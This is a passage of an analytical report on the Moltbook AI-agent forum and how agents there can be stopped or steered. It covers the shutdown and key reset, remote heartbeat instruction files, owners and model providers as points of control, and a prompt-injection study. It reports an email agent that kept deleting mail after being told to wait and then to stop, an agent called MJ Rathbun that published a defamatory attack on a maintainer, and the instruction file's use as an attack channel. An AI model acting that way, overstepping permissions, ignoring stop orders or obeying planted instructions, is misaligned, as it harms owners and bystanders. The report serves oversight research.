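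Without a reset, heartbeat agents would have returned first, on their next scheduled visit, usually within a few hours, while prompted agents would have waited for their owners to notice that the forum was open. Li writes that the reset held autonomous agents back until their owners acted. But he also reports that the share of autonomous agents rose from 9.2% between 30 January and 2 February to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and says this happened because heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration". If Moltbook cancelled every key, the second explanation can't be right.

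The outage may also have distorted the measure. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, and the shutdown creates a single gap of 48 hours. With nine normal gaps and one long one, the mean gap is 8.4 hours and the standard deviation is 13.2 hours. The coefficient is then about 1.6, so the agent counts as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. It would need almost 100 gaps to get back below 1, which would take longer than the fourteen days that Li studied.

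This affects the early returners more than the rest. Many of them had presumably posted before the shutdown, so their records would include the long gap. Agents that posted only before the shutdown or joined some time afterwards have no such gap, and they lower the overall share of irregular posters. Li says he left out gaps of less than a second, but he doesn't describe a similar step for the outage. Unless he removed it, the outage could account for a large part of the difference between 87.7% and 36.9%.

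The 36.9% is also out of date. Li posted the first version of his preprint on 7 February. It covered 7,807 authors with at least three posts, of whom about 37% were irregular. The latest version, dated 12 February, covers 9,838 authors with at least five posts, of whom 54.8% are irregular. In it, Li still compares the early returners with the old 36.9% and reports the same test statistic to two decimal places. Using the new share would shrink the difference from 51 percentage points to 33. This is only a rough guide, because the 87.7% also comes from the earlier analysis and would need recalculating.

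Because the dates are uncertain, the authors Li counted may not have been the first to return. If Moltbook reopened on 2 February, the six hours he examined began a full day after the restart.

There is also reason to doubt that irregular posting indicates human prompting. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents, even though they were plainly automated. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that posting rose and fell with the time of day and attributed this to the owners' time zones. Human prompting could explain that pattern, but so could agents running on laptops that their owners close at night.

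Li acknowledges that he could not check his labels against posts known to be prompted or autonomous. He also says he worked under extreme time pressure, relied heavily on AI tools and may have left errors in the paper. His reconnection result is good evidence that a key reset brings attentive owners back first, but weak evidence about who decided what the agents posted.

### What the shutdown changed

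The shutdown allowed one operator to stop every agent from posting on Moltbook without having to find or persuade their owners. After the reset, no existing agent could return until someone had given it a new key, which a simple restart would not have required.

A reset is a useful way to clear out agents that nobody looks after. Of the 629 agents that Li classed as autonomous in his first dataset, 474 posted nothing on the days he later added to the data. He suspects that many were experiments their owners had abandoned. Some may have come back after the reset and stopped for other reasons, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the reset alone.

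Promotional posts rose from 20.1% of all posts before the shutdown to 28.0% in the days after it. Li infers that advertisers had the strongest reason to reconnect quickly after the reset. But promotion had been rising since the launch, so the shutdown may have had little to do with the increase.

The share of posts hostile to humans, by contrast, fell from 0.43% before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Li takes this as a sign that these posts depended on people who had to reconnect their agents. A simpler explanation is that the topic had probably gone out of fashion, since its share kept falling long after the restart. In the earlier version of his paper, with data up to 5 February, the share after the restart was 0.14%. It fell to 0.06% in the later version, which added five more days.

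The shutdown did not calm the forum for long. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that commenting peaked between 4 and 6 February, within days of the reopening. The four-account comment flood came on 5 February. Those accounts had written a total of 120 comments on 31 January, so whoever ran them had evidently obtained at least one new key.

OpenClaw runs on its users' own hardware, according to Fortune, so the shutdown did not stop the agents. They could still read email, run code or visit other forums, and they kept whatever they had saved from Moltbook.

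The reset cancelled Moltbook's own keys but could not cancel the OpenAI keys in private messages. Those remained valid until OpenAI or their owners cancelled them, and owners first had to learn that their agents had shared them.

### Who would have closed the forum without a breach

The open database made it unusually easy to decide to shut Moltbook down. Outside experts could prove the fault in minutes, Schlicht didn't have to judge what the agents were saying, and a journalist had made it embarrassing to wait. It was also clear that the forum could safely reopen once Moltbook had closed the tables and issued new keys.

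Harmful behaviour by agents is rarely such a clear case. If thousands of agents began to spread a scam, someone would have to decide how many posts were too many, whether to silence the harmless agents too, and what had to change before the forum could reopen. Restarting the server wouldn't alter the agents' prompts or memories, so the same posts might resume.

Schlicht was best placed to make that decision, but he wasn't following what his AI moderator did, and he had a fast-growing site to protect. Supabase could have cut off the database, but it had no reason to read the posts, and a hosting company would normally need a complaint or a violation of its terms before it acted. A privacy regulator might have had grounds to step in, but only because the breach had leaked email addresses.

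The days after the restart give some idea of what would have happened. On the busiest of them, agents wrote about 13 times as many comments as on an average day in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. Moltbook may have acted against individual accounts, but the forum stayed open.

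## Moltbook's instruction files as a means of control

Closing Moltbook's server stopped agents from posting there but left them running on their owners' machines. The operator can also change what the agents do by editing a text file on the server. An agent that follows Moltbook's setup downloads this file regularly and carries out the steps in it.

### How an agent comes to follow the files

An agent saves four files when it joins Moltbook, according to the installation commands that Willison copied out on 30 January. They are skill.md, which the owner's first message points to; heartbeat.md, a checklist for visits; messaging.md, a guide to private messages; and a small file of package information. Moltbook can't alter these saved copies afterwards.

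Moltbook's continuing influence comes from a task that the agent adds to HEARTBEAT.md, the owner's task list for OpenClaw's timer. The task is to fetch a separate lowercase file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server "and follow it", so the agent works from whatever version is there that day.

When the timer goes off, OpenClaw sends the model a standard prompt. In late January, when the program was still called Moltbot, its documented default prompt included "Read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists" and "Follow it strictly." The model follows the owner's list in HEARTBEAT.md, which leads it to Moltbook's file. The owner agreed to this once, at installation, and doesn't have to approve later versions of that file.

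Changes to skill.md may take longer to reach agents. Goldberg writes in *The Mechanics Behind MoltBook* that agents also download this file every four hours, but the routine he quotes mentions only heartbeat.md. An agent that doesn't download skill.md again will keep using its saved copy, including any rules that Moltbook has since changed.

### Four hours or 30 minutes

Descriptions of Moltbook give the interval between agents' visits as either four hours or 30 minutes, and both were correct at different times. The task that Willison copied in January began "If 4+ hours since last Moltbook check". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February, and they quote a later version of the task that begins "If 30 minutes have passed". *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026), published by the security company Tenable on 9 February, still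 gives the interval as four hours.

Existing agents may also have been slow to switch to the new interval. The interval is set in the task on the owner's machine, so an agent that joined in January would keep the four-hour interval until someone, or the agent itself, rewrote the task. The forum probably had agents on both schedules for some time.

OpenClaw's own timer sets another limit. By default, it wakes agents every 30 minutes, or every hour with some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models, according to OpenClaw's documentation. An agent that wakes once an hour can't visit every 30 minutes, whatever Moltbook recommends. Owners can also replace the whole routine. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) used its own seven-step HEARTBEAT.md and woke its agents every 20 minutes, producing about 400 sessions per agent in a week.

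Even an agent on the 30-minute schedule did not have to do much on each visit. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, by the security firm Zenity Labs, reviewed a version of heartbeat.md that suggested checking private messages every time, but the feed only "Every few hours", and posting "When you have something to share". Moltbook described this rhythm as a reminder rather than a strict rule, which seems inconsistent with OpenClaw's prompt to follow the list strictly.

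### Six changes and what happened afterwards

To find out how much the files affected behaviour, Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 old copies from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The copies date from 30 January to 5 March: 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md, which sets limits on agents. By comparing successive copies, they identified six changes. They compared forum activity in the seven days before each change with activity in the seven days after it, but had only four days of data after the last change.

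| Date | Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with at least one comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | First-day limits for new agents: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new community | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
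| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser advice on following other agents | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | Redesigned visiting checklist | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change behaviour immediately, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. This is to be expected, because the server can refuse a new agent's twenty-first comment whatever the agent's model or prompt, while advice has an effect only if the model has the text in its context and acts on it.

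Zenity Labs found that Moltbook enforced some limits on posting. New accounts could publish only once every two hours, and older ones once every 30 minutes. When the researchers posted the same text twice, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours, and then for a week when they repeated it again. They could still post more often by using several accounts.

But the server may not enforce a limit written in a file, and the Passau analysis doesn't always distinguish written limits from enforced ones. Five days after Moltbook introduced the limit of 100 comments a day, the four accounts behind the February comment flood exceeded it by a factor of about 300. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that a rush of new agents hid the limit's effect, but a simpler explanation is that the server wasn't enforcing it.

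The limits on new agents look more successful, since first-day actions fell by 88%. However, new agents still published an average of 3.57 posts on their first day, so some must have exceeded the maximum of three. Some accounts may have registered more than a day before their first recorded action, so that the limits no longer applied to them, or the server may have let some extra posts through.

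Almost all of the fall was therefore in comments, which dropped from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. A limit of 20 could cause such a large drop if a few agents had written most of the earlier comments. But comments were falling across the whole forum, from a peak of 2.2 million a day between 4 and 6 February to fewer than 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February. The first-day limits can't explain that collapse because they didn't apply to older agents, and whatever caused it probably affected new agents too.

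The cryptocurrency ban is even weaker evidence. It was a line in skill.md: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." Cryptocurrency posts in m/general fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that other posts there, which the ban didn't cover, fell almost as much, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, or 79%. Most of the drop probably came from the end of a burst of bulk posting that had reached 148,897 posts in a day during the week before the ban.

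The puzzle of 25 February may have worked better than the researchers think. They call it a failure because the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, but most of the new posts never passed the puzzle. Multiplying the study's percentages by its daily totals shows that verified posts rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while posts awaiting verification rose from about 3,500 to 21,100. If Moltbook kept the waiting posts out of public view, the puzzle held back most of the surge. However, the researchers' crawler could collect these posts, so some agents may have been able to read them too.

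### The March redesign

Around 1 March, Moltbook replaced an eight-step checklist in heartbeat.md with a four-step one that made replying to comments on an agent's own posts the top priority and added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." Daily posts fell by 48%, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute directly to the new line. This was the largest fall they link to any of the six changes.

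The paper also counts the redesign as a hard constraint, but the line is soft guidance because agents can ignore it. If the line did halve the number of posts, the operator of an agent forum can achieve a lot with well-worded advice placed where agents read it on every visit.

The fall may have had other causes. Posting had surged after 25 February and may have been returning to normal. The new level of 17,616 posts a day was still 45% above the level before the surge.

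It is also unclear whether the drop lasted. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that Moltbook's own count on 29 March was 2,364,747 posts, about 1.05 million more than the Passau researchers had collected by 9 March. If all of these were posted in the 20 days between, the average would be more than 52,000 a day. The real average was lower by an unknown amount, because the difference includes earlier posts that the Passau crawler missed.

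### Advice and steps

The main evidence that a checklist works better than advice comes from voting. Moltbook's skill.md had long included advice to upvote helpful posts, and agents rarely voted on comments. The March checklist included the instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy", and the share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

That is a small increase, and the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly over the same period. Agents also didn't return to their own threads more often, although this was now their top priority. The original author took part in 12.7% of threads, down from 13.1%. Four days may be too short to judge, but so far the figures don't show that agents reliably do something once it becomes a step in their instructions.

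The explanation still makes sense, because an agent reads heartbeat.md on each visit, with a prompt to follow it, but may not have read skill.md since it joined. Examples may matter more than either file. In all 41 copies, the sample commands for publishing a post used m/general as the destination. Even without the token-minting spam, m/general would hold about 23% of the forum's posts, while half of the communities had no more than two posts each. Some agents probably copied the sample command and changed only the text, though agents might also have chosen a community called "general" without any example.

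### What a before-and-after comparison can't prove

Zerhoudi and colleagues treat the six changes as natural experiments, but they have no comparison group of agents unaffected by each change. Anything else that happened in the same two weeks could have caused the difference. The shutdown and the key reset happened in the week before the 5 February change, and the comment flood happened on the day of the change.

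The population of agents also changed. The researchers counted 24,478 new agents in the week before 8 February and 68,629 in the week after. If many of the later arrivals were idle accounts or simple posting scripts, they would have commented less than earlier agents even without a limit.

The dates are also uncertain, because an archived copy proves only that Moltbook had changed a file by the time the archive saved it. The change may have come days earlier. The Wayback Machine first captured the March checklist on 5 March, and the researchers place the redesign around 1 March. They say they divided the data at 5 March, but the column headings in their results give 1 March.

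Owners' instructions also affect the results. *When Agents Talk* notes that owners write the files that set an agent's personality, posting rules and subjects, and therefore treats harmful posts as a possible result of the owner's choices. If many owners told their agents to post less in early March, the forum's daily total would have fallen whether or not Moltbook edited heartbeat.md.

Moltbook could resolve much of this uncertainty by giving a new checklist to a random half of its agents for a week. Both halves would be exposed to the same outages, news and spam, so a lasting difference between them would very probably be due to the checklist.

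### How quickly a stop order would spread

Moltbook could put an order to stop in heartbeat.md, although none of the six changes was one. It could also ask agents to alert their owners, delete notes they had saved from the forum and remove the Moltbook task from their lists, none of which would happen if it only took the server offline.

How quickly such an order spreads depends on how often agents fetch the file. If every agent checks once every T minutes, and their visits are spread evenly over time, the order reaches a share t/T of the agents after t minutes and all of them after T minutes. After ten minutes, it has reached a third of agents on a 30-minute schedule, but only about 4% of those on a four-hour schedule.

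Agents can keep posting until their next visit, when they read the order. Li puts activity on 31 January at nearly 43,000 posts a day, or about 30 a minute. If agents visit every T minutes and post at a steady rate until they read the order, the average wait is T/2 minutes and the forum receives about 15T more posts.

| | Check every 30 minutes | Check every four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached after 55 seconds | 3.1% | 0.4% |
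| After 10 minutes | 33.3% | 4.2% |
| After 30 minutes | 100% | 12.5% |
| After two hours | 100% | 50% |
| Further posts before all agents have the order | About 450 | About 3,600 |

The 55 seconds in the table is the median time to a first comment on posts that received any. If Moltbook issued a stop order the moment a harmful post appeared, the order would reach about 3% of agents in those 55 seconds, even on the faster schedule. It would come too late to prevent the first responses, but it could help end a scam that lasted for hours.

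This calculation overestimates the number of posts from agents that post only during scheduled visits. They fetch the file before doing anything else on the forum, so they would read the order before posting again and add almost nothing to the totals in the last row. Nearly all of those posts would come from agents that are also active between visits because an owner prompts them or a script runs them.

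It is too optimistic about everyone else, because it assumes that all agents fetch the file and obey it. Li classed only 15.3% of frequent posters as having regular timing. His measure is unreliable, and an agent with irregular timing may still read the file, but the busiest accounts clearly didn't depend on half-hourly visits. One account in the Passau data performed 58,995 actions, typically 0.012 seconds apart. A program that fast is probably sending batches of prepared commands and doesn't need to download a checklist first.

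A stop order in heartbeat.md would work best on ordinary agents and might miss the accounts that caused the emergency. Moltbook could stop those accounts by cancelling their keys. It would need to keep heartbeat.md online while it blocked posting, since agents can't read the order if the server is switched off.

### The same file in an attacker's hands

Anyone who could edit heartbeat.md could use the same route to give every agent harmful instructions. The AI security company Irregular compares the arrangement to an "opt-in botnet". A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge, whereas the owners of Moltbook agents connect their machines voluntarily. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* warns that an attacker could take over the distribution of the files or a maintainer could misuse it.

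When Moltbook shortened the interval between agents' visits from four hours to 30 minutes, it allowed both stop orders and attacks to reach agents eight times faster. If Moltbook replaced a malicious file after half an hour, the file would already have reached every agent on the 30-minute schedule, compared with one in eight on the four-hour schedule.

The attacker also has an easier task than someone issuing a stop order, because stealing passwords may need only a few agents to obey, while a stop order fails if a few busy agents ignore it. Zenity Labs within a week got more than 1,000 agents to act on harmless instructions in ordinary posts, a much less official source than the instruction files.

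Restoring the correct file might not end the attack. Irregular notes that an OpenClaw agent can edit its own HEARTBEAT.md, so an instruction it copies there becomes a standing task on the owner's machine. The agent could then repeat the task without visiting Moltbook again.

An operator could reduce this danger by limiting what the file can do. If OpenClaw accepted only a few fixed signals from Moltbook, such as "stop" and "resume", an attacker who controlled the file could stop the agents but couldn't send them new tasks. But Moltbook could also no longer use the file to change how agents write, vote or reply.

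### When an agent should ask its owner

The files also contain rules about when to involve a person. Goldberg, who works for the security company Knostic, quotes an instruction to tell the owner when another agent asks a question only the owner can answer, or when "you're mentioned in something controversial". Under these rules, agents should not bother their owners with votes or "normal friendly replies you can handle".

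These rules would save owners many unnecessary interruptions. But as Goldberg points out, the agent decides what counts as routine. If it misjudges a situation, it acts on the mistake and doesn't report it. A manipulated agent is especially likely to do this, because an attacker can make a dangerous request look like friendly conversation.

Tenable's researcher came close to testing this while posing as an agent and asking others for interviews, with questions such as "What's the best thing about your human?" Much of what came back was spam, but some replies gave owners' first names or hobbies, and others on the forum described their owners' hardware and software. Tenable could not be sure which accounts were real agents, and it considers none of this information particularly sensitive on its own. Still, an agent could easily treat each answer as a normal friendly reply, even if it contained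 information that its owner might not want shared with a stranger.

Such errors are hard to spot because OpenClaw by default hides heartbeat runs that end without an alert. An owner who gets no alert can't tell whether nothing happened or the agent misjudged something that did happen.

Private messages have a stricter rule. Tenable confirms that an owner must approve every new conversation, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether the request is routine. But if the agent submits the approval itself using its API key, the server can't verify that the owner agreed. Requiring owners to confirm on a page where only they can log in would solve that problem, but it would not cover what the agent writes after the conversation is approved.

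## Agent owners and model providers as points of control

If Moltbook's operator can't or won't stop an agent, the agent's owner or model provider may be able to. In an emergency, one of them has to notice the problem, or someone else has to find and tell them.

### Who owns the agents on Moltbook

The Moltbook database that Wiz found exposed at the end of January listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, or 88 agents per person. Wiz concluded that the platform was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

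That average is misleading. A January version of Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026), which survives on an unofficial mirror, allowed each X account to claim one agent, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly all linked X accounts had exactly one. The 17,000 owners therefore probably accounted for about 17,000 agents, or 1.1% of the total, and the other 98.9% would have had no recorded owner.

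Wiz's explanation for the large total fits this reading. Moltbook set no limit on registrations, so anyone could use a short script to create millions of agents without claiming them. Some people may well have run fleets of bots, but they couldn't be identified from the database. Moltbook could have emailed every owner if 17,000 people had really owned 88 agents each, but it had no email address for unclaimed agents.

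Even a claimed agent may have an anonymous owner. Claiming requires an email address and an X account, and the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh pointed out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the X account can be unverified. The procedure shows that one person controls both the agent and the X account, but doesn't identify that person. In January, a stranger could perhaps have claimed somebody else's agent, because the open database included each agent's claim token, the code for claiming it, though Wiz doesn't report that anyone did.

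The reverse captcha that Moltbook added in February does not help to find agents' owners. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* notes that people could type the posting commands by hand, and the captcha doesn't show who wrote the text posted after it.

By October, 214,000 of Moltbook's 2.92 million registered agents (7.3%) had a verified owner. That is more than twelve times the number of owners Wiz found, while the number of registered agents has only about doubled. The other 2.7 million still lack the tie to a human owner that attracted Meta to the forum, though many of them have probably never posted. Garcia counted only about 185,000 active agents, so the share of active agents with a verified owner could be far higher than 7.3%. Moltbook's totals don't show how many active agents have one.

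### What Meta's terms make owners answer for

The January terms divided responsibility oddly. They made agents "responsible for the content they post" and owners responsible for monitoring and managing their agents. But an agent has no money and loses nothing by apologising, so the first half of the rule left an injured person with nobody to seek redress from.

The terms that Moltbook introduced in March, after its sale to Meta, make users "solely responsible" for their agents "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, which relays a report by The Verge. Digital Today adds that the terms grant agents no legal rights and allow users as young as 13, so a child may be solely responsible for an agent.

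Under Moltbook's terms, an owner whose agent breaks the rules can no longer object that it acted alone. This makes it easier for Moltbook to penalise owners, but only those it can identify. The terms bind only people who have accepted them and cover what happens on Moltbook, so they would do little for someone an agent attacks on another website.

Moltbook may have reset its API keys a second time to enforce the new terms. Claw Times, a minor site and a weak source, reports that Moltbook cancelled all older keys on 16 March and required owners to accept the terms and complete a human verification before their agents could return. After the February shutdown, owners had needed only a new key. If the March report is right, many of the 2.7 million unverified agents may still be counted in the total but unable to post.

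### A forum that ties agents to no one

The forum 1F916 doesn't try to find out who owns its agents. Under the rules published with its source code, an agent registers and receives a secret key without giving an email address or a person's name. The forum treats whoever holds the key as the member, even if they stole it.

1F916 relies on hard limits instead. Each agent may publish one post, 20 comments and 50 votes a day. The software rejects near-duplicates but filters nothing else. *The Agent Record* (The 1F916 Protocol Project, 2026), dated 12 August, claims more than 600 agents. If 600 agents each published their daily post, one person could read them all in five hours at 30 seconds per post. Nobody could have read every post on Moltbook. But those 600 agents could also write up to 12,000 comments a day. The limits also apply per agent, not per person, so someone with ten keys could publish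 ten posts a day.

One person, the forum's human "landlord", can still shut it down because they hold the domain and the hosting account. The landlord can also veto changes, while an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude maintains the code. If a member spread a scam, the landlord could take the whole site offline or have the member's key blocked, but would have no owner to contact.

The project tries to make agents accountable by recording what they do. Each agent has a log that the registry can add entries to but shouldn't remove them from. Every entry contains a hash (a short code computed from the content) of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The registry signs a summary of the log every five minutes. Independent witnesses can countersign the summaries and publish them elsewhere, which would expose a registry that later rewrote the log. An agent can also record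 the hash of its memory file, so anyone who later has the file can check whether it has changed.

The 1F916 Protocol Project concedes that a person with full control of the machine can still make an agent do anything, but argues that the log keeps that person from denying it. An owner whom nobody can identify, however, has little need to deny anything. The system is also new, and by August no independent team had rebuilt the verification software from the written specification.

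### Summer Yue's email agent

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't guarantee that it can be stopped quickly. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had an OpenClaw agent that got out of hand. After it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, she connected it to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she also told it, "don't action until I tell you to".

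On 23 February, Yue wrote on X that the agent had started deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she later told the agent that it had kept going "until I killed all the processes on the host". She therefore stopped it by shutting down the program on her own computer, after all her messages to the model had failed.

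According to Yue, whose explanation is recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), it started when the agent lost her instruction during context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, and the model continues from the summary. Yue's main inbox was larger than the test inbox, so the session presumably reached the limit sooner, and the summary left out the condition that the agent had to wait, though the model still had the task of clearing an inbox.

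Weeks of good results on the test inbox were weak evidence that the agent was safe, because the fault appears only when a session gets long. The instruction to wait was soft guidance, and it lasted only as long as it stayed in the model's context. A hard constraint would have protected Yue better, such as email access that let the agent read and label messages but not delete them. The agent also promised her that it wouldn't happen again, but unless the software saved that promise to a file, the next compaction could have removed it too.

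Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop. Her messages may have waited in a queue while the program worked through earlier commands, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. CoClaw notes that no session logs or developer report are public, so outsiders can't tell which happened. The extent of the damage is also uncertain. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete them.

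PC Gamer blamed the incident on a rookie error, and Yue took an avoidable risk by giving the agent permission to delete mail in her main inbox. But she had advantages over most owners, since she works on AI safety, was watching when the trouble began, and could reach the computer within minutes. An owner on a plane might have had to withdraw the agent's access to the email account or cancel its model key instead, both of which can work remotely if the owner thinks of them in time.

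### MJ Rathbun and its unknown owner

The owner of an agent called MJ Rathbun also had the power to stop it, but left it running for days after it attacked Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. Matplotlib is a free program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. The project accepts new code only if a person who understands the code vouches for it. In February 2026, Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, submitted a request to change matplotlib's code on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Shambaugh closed it.

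The agent then collected information about Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. The post included some invented details. The agent later posted an apology, but the original post stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh did not know whom to ask to stop it.

In a follow-up post, Shambaugh used GitHub data to show that Rathbun had been active for 59 hours without a long break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. A person could hardly have kept this up by hand, so a program was almost certainly doing the work. The attack appeared eight hours in, and the owner could still have ordered it with a single message.

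Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to come forward, anonymously if necessary. To prove ownership, he asked the owner to send him a unique code privately and then publish it from one of the agent's accounts. Like Moltbook's claim procedure, this would show that the sender controlled the agent without revealing the sender's name.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner, still anonymous, responded in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". In the statement, which Shambaugh quotes at length, the owner says they told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders and write a blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

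Rathbun was therefore asking its owner about some decisions. The owner could have used those messages to supervise it but told it to stop asking. When the agent reported the angry reactions after the attack, the owner's only correction was "you should act more professional".

The owner also published Rathbun's SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!" but no instruction to harm anyone. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it, and the owner couldn't say when some of the combative lines had appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and may have picked up material there. A record of the file's hashes, like the one 1F916 offers, could have shown when those lines were added if somebody had kept the old versions.

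Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an agent. These estimates are the judgement of one careful person, who was also the target of the attack. The speed of the research and the style of the posts favour the first explanation, but the owner is anonymous, had reason to play down any involvement, and published no activity logs. Gizmodo found some of the more alarmed reactions to the story too credulous.

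Rathbun kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut it down, and the agent's GitHub account then went inactive. *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* (2026), a post on the security company Sysdig's community forum, reports that the account announced the end of its operations. The owner probably switched the agent off, but neither report of the shutdown identifies who did it.

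GitHub might have acted sooner, since the agent submitted code and published its blog through the site. But Shambaugh asked GitHub's staff not to delete the account, because he wanted a public record of what happened. Suspending the account would have stopped the agent from posting there while preserving the evidence.

### What a model provider can cut off

If nobody can find an agent's owner, the model provider may still be able to stop it. An agent that uses a company's model over the internet sends an API key with each request, so the company knows which account to charge. If the provider cancels the key, the next request fails. OpenClaw keeps running and its timer still goes off, but without a model the agent can't write posts or decide on new commands anywhere. Cancelling the key would also have stopped Yue's agent, except for any commands the model had already issued.

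The provider also receives everything the model reads, most of which never reaches the forum. A provider could in principle find many of Moltbook's agents among its own customers by searching for requests that include the forum's instruction file. But it sees only the requests it handles. Rathbun's owner switched between models from several companies, so no single provider received all of the agent's requests, and losing access to one wouldn't have stopped the agent for long.

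An API key identifies the account that pays, which may not belong to the person at fault. If a stranger ran a harmful agent on one of the OpenAI keys exposed in Moltbook's database, OpenAI could stop the agent by cancelling the key, but this would also cut off the key's owner and any other software that used the key.

In the Rathbun case, bystanders seem to have tried to trigger a provider's safeguard themselves. Commenters on Shambaugh's follow-up wrote that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to answer, presumably to block the agent whenever it read those pages. Rathbun carried on, as one would expect if it was using another company's model at the time. The phrase may have affected Shambaugh instead. Chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research his case. He attributed this to their safety filters.

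Providers can also make agents more expensive to run, without shutting them down, by restricting how owners pay. In 2026, Anthropic restricted OpenClaw's use of its subscriptions. With a flat monthly subscription, an owner pays nothing extra when an agent runs more often, within the plan's limits. An owner who loses that option can pay for each request, where the provider allows it, or connect another company's model.

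The cost could still reduce the number of neglected agents. An agent that runs every 30 minutes will run 1,440 times in a 30-day month. If each run cost five cents, the owner would owe $72, and someone who had forgotten about the agent would probably notice the bill. A spammer who earns more than that from the posts would keep paying. The restriction also affects harmless agents as much as harmful ones, because it depends on the payment method, not on what the agent does.

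Providers have no such power over open models, which owners can download and run themselves. In February, Shambaugh said agents like Rathbun run on a mixture of commercial and open models, using software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. He argued that no central actor could shut them down and expected the open models to become more capable.

How much this weakens the provider's position depends on what the owner wants to do. The token-minting posts in m/general needed no language model, and repetitive comments and simple scams don't need a very good one. Researching a stranger and writing a personal attack takes a more capable model, and the largest open models need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has. An owner can rent a server for them, but then depends on a hosting company.

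| How the owner runs the model | Who can cut it off | How the owner can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's model, paid per request | The provider | Open a new account or change provider |
| Provider's model, on a subscription | The provider | Pay per request or change provider |
| Open model on a rented server | The hosting company | Rent a server elsewhere |
| Open model on the owner's computer | Anyone with access to the computer | Restart it or move it to another machine |

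A provider is most useful as a point of control when an agent's owner is careless or can't be reached, because an owner who expects to lose access can set up a second provider or a local model in advance.

### Autonomous AI or people running bots

Observers have disagreed since Moltbook's first week about whether its AI agents are acting on their own or people are using bots to put on a show. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent", in a remark that Wiz quotes. Fortune thought that Wiz's finding about human-run fleets of bots might be enough to undermine such ideas.

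The sceptics have several good arguments. People could post by hand or write a SOUL.md file that made an agent more likely to produce something funny or alarming. To thezvi, the posts looked normal, imitative and performative, as one would expect from models trained on human forums. Li's timing data also suggest a lot of human prompting, although the measure is unreliable. Shambaugh cites Li's study as evidence that people posing as bots produced about 54% of the activity, but irregular posting times cannot prove this.

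Language models can, however, have strange conversations without a human scripting them. In *Best Of Moltbook* (2026), Scott Alexander notes that two copies of Claude, left to talk freely, tend to drift into discussions of cosmic bliss. Platformer finds Moltbook largely in line with earlier research on bots. In the 2023 Smallville project, researchers at Stanford and Google had 25 agents play the inhabitants of a small town, and some social behaviour emerged, though the agents needed a good deal of prompting. These examples make it plausible that agents wrote many of the odd posts unaided, but they don't show that any particular post was written that way. A post can also be both spontaneous and imitative.

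Alexander later suggested on Astral Codex Ten that a more useful test is whether Moltbook changes what agents do elsewhere. If agents start a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, do they stop using tools in their ordinary work? Nobody has reported that. But Zhang and colleagues found an effect of the same kind, in which false claims from a replica of the forum could influence agents in later sessions. Rathbun might be another example if its time on Moltbook helped shape its personality file, but nobody can show that it did without the file's older versions.

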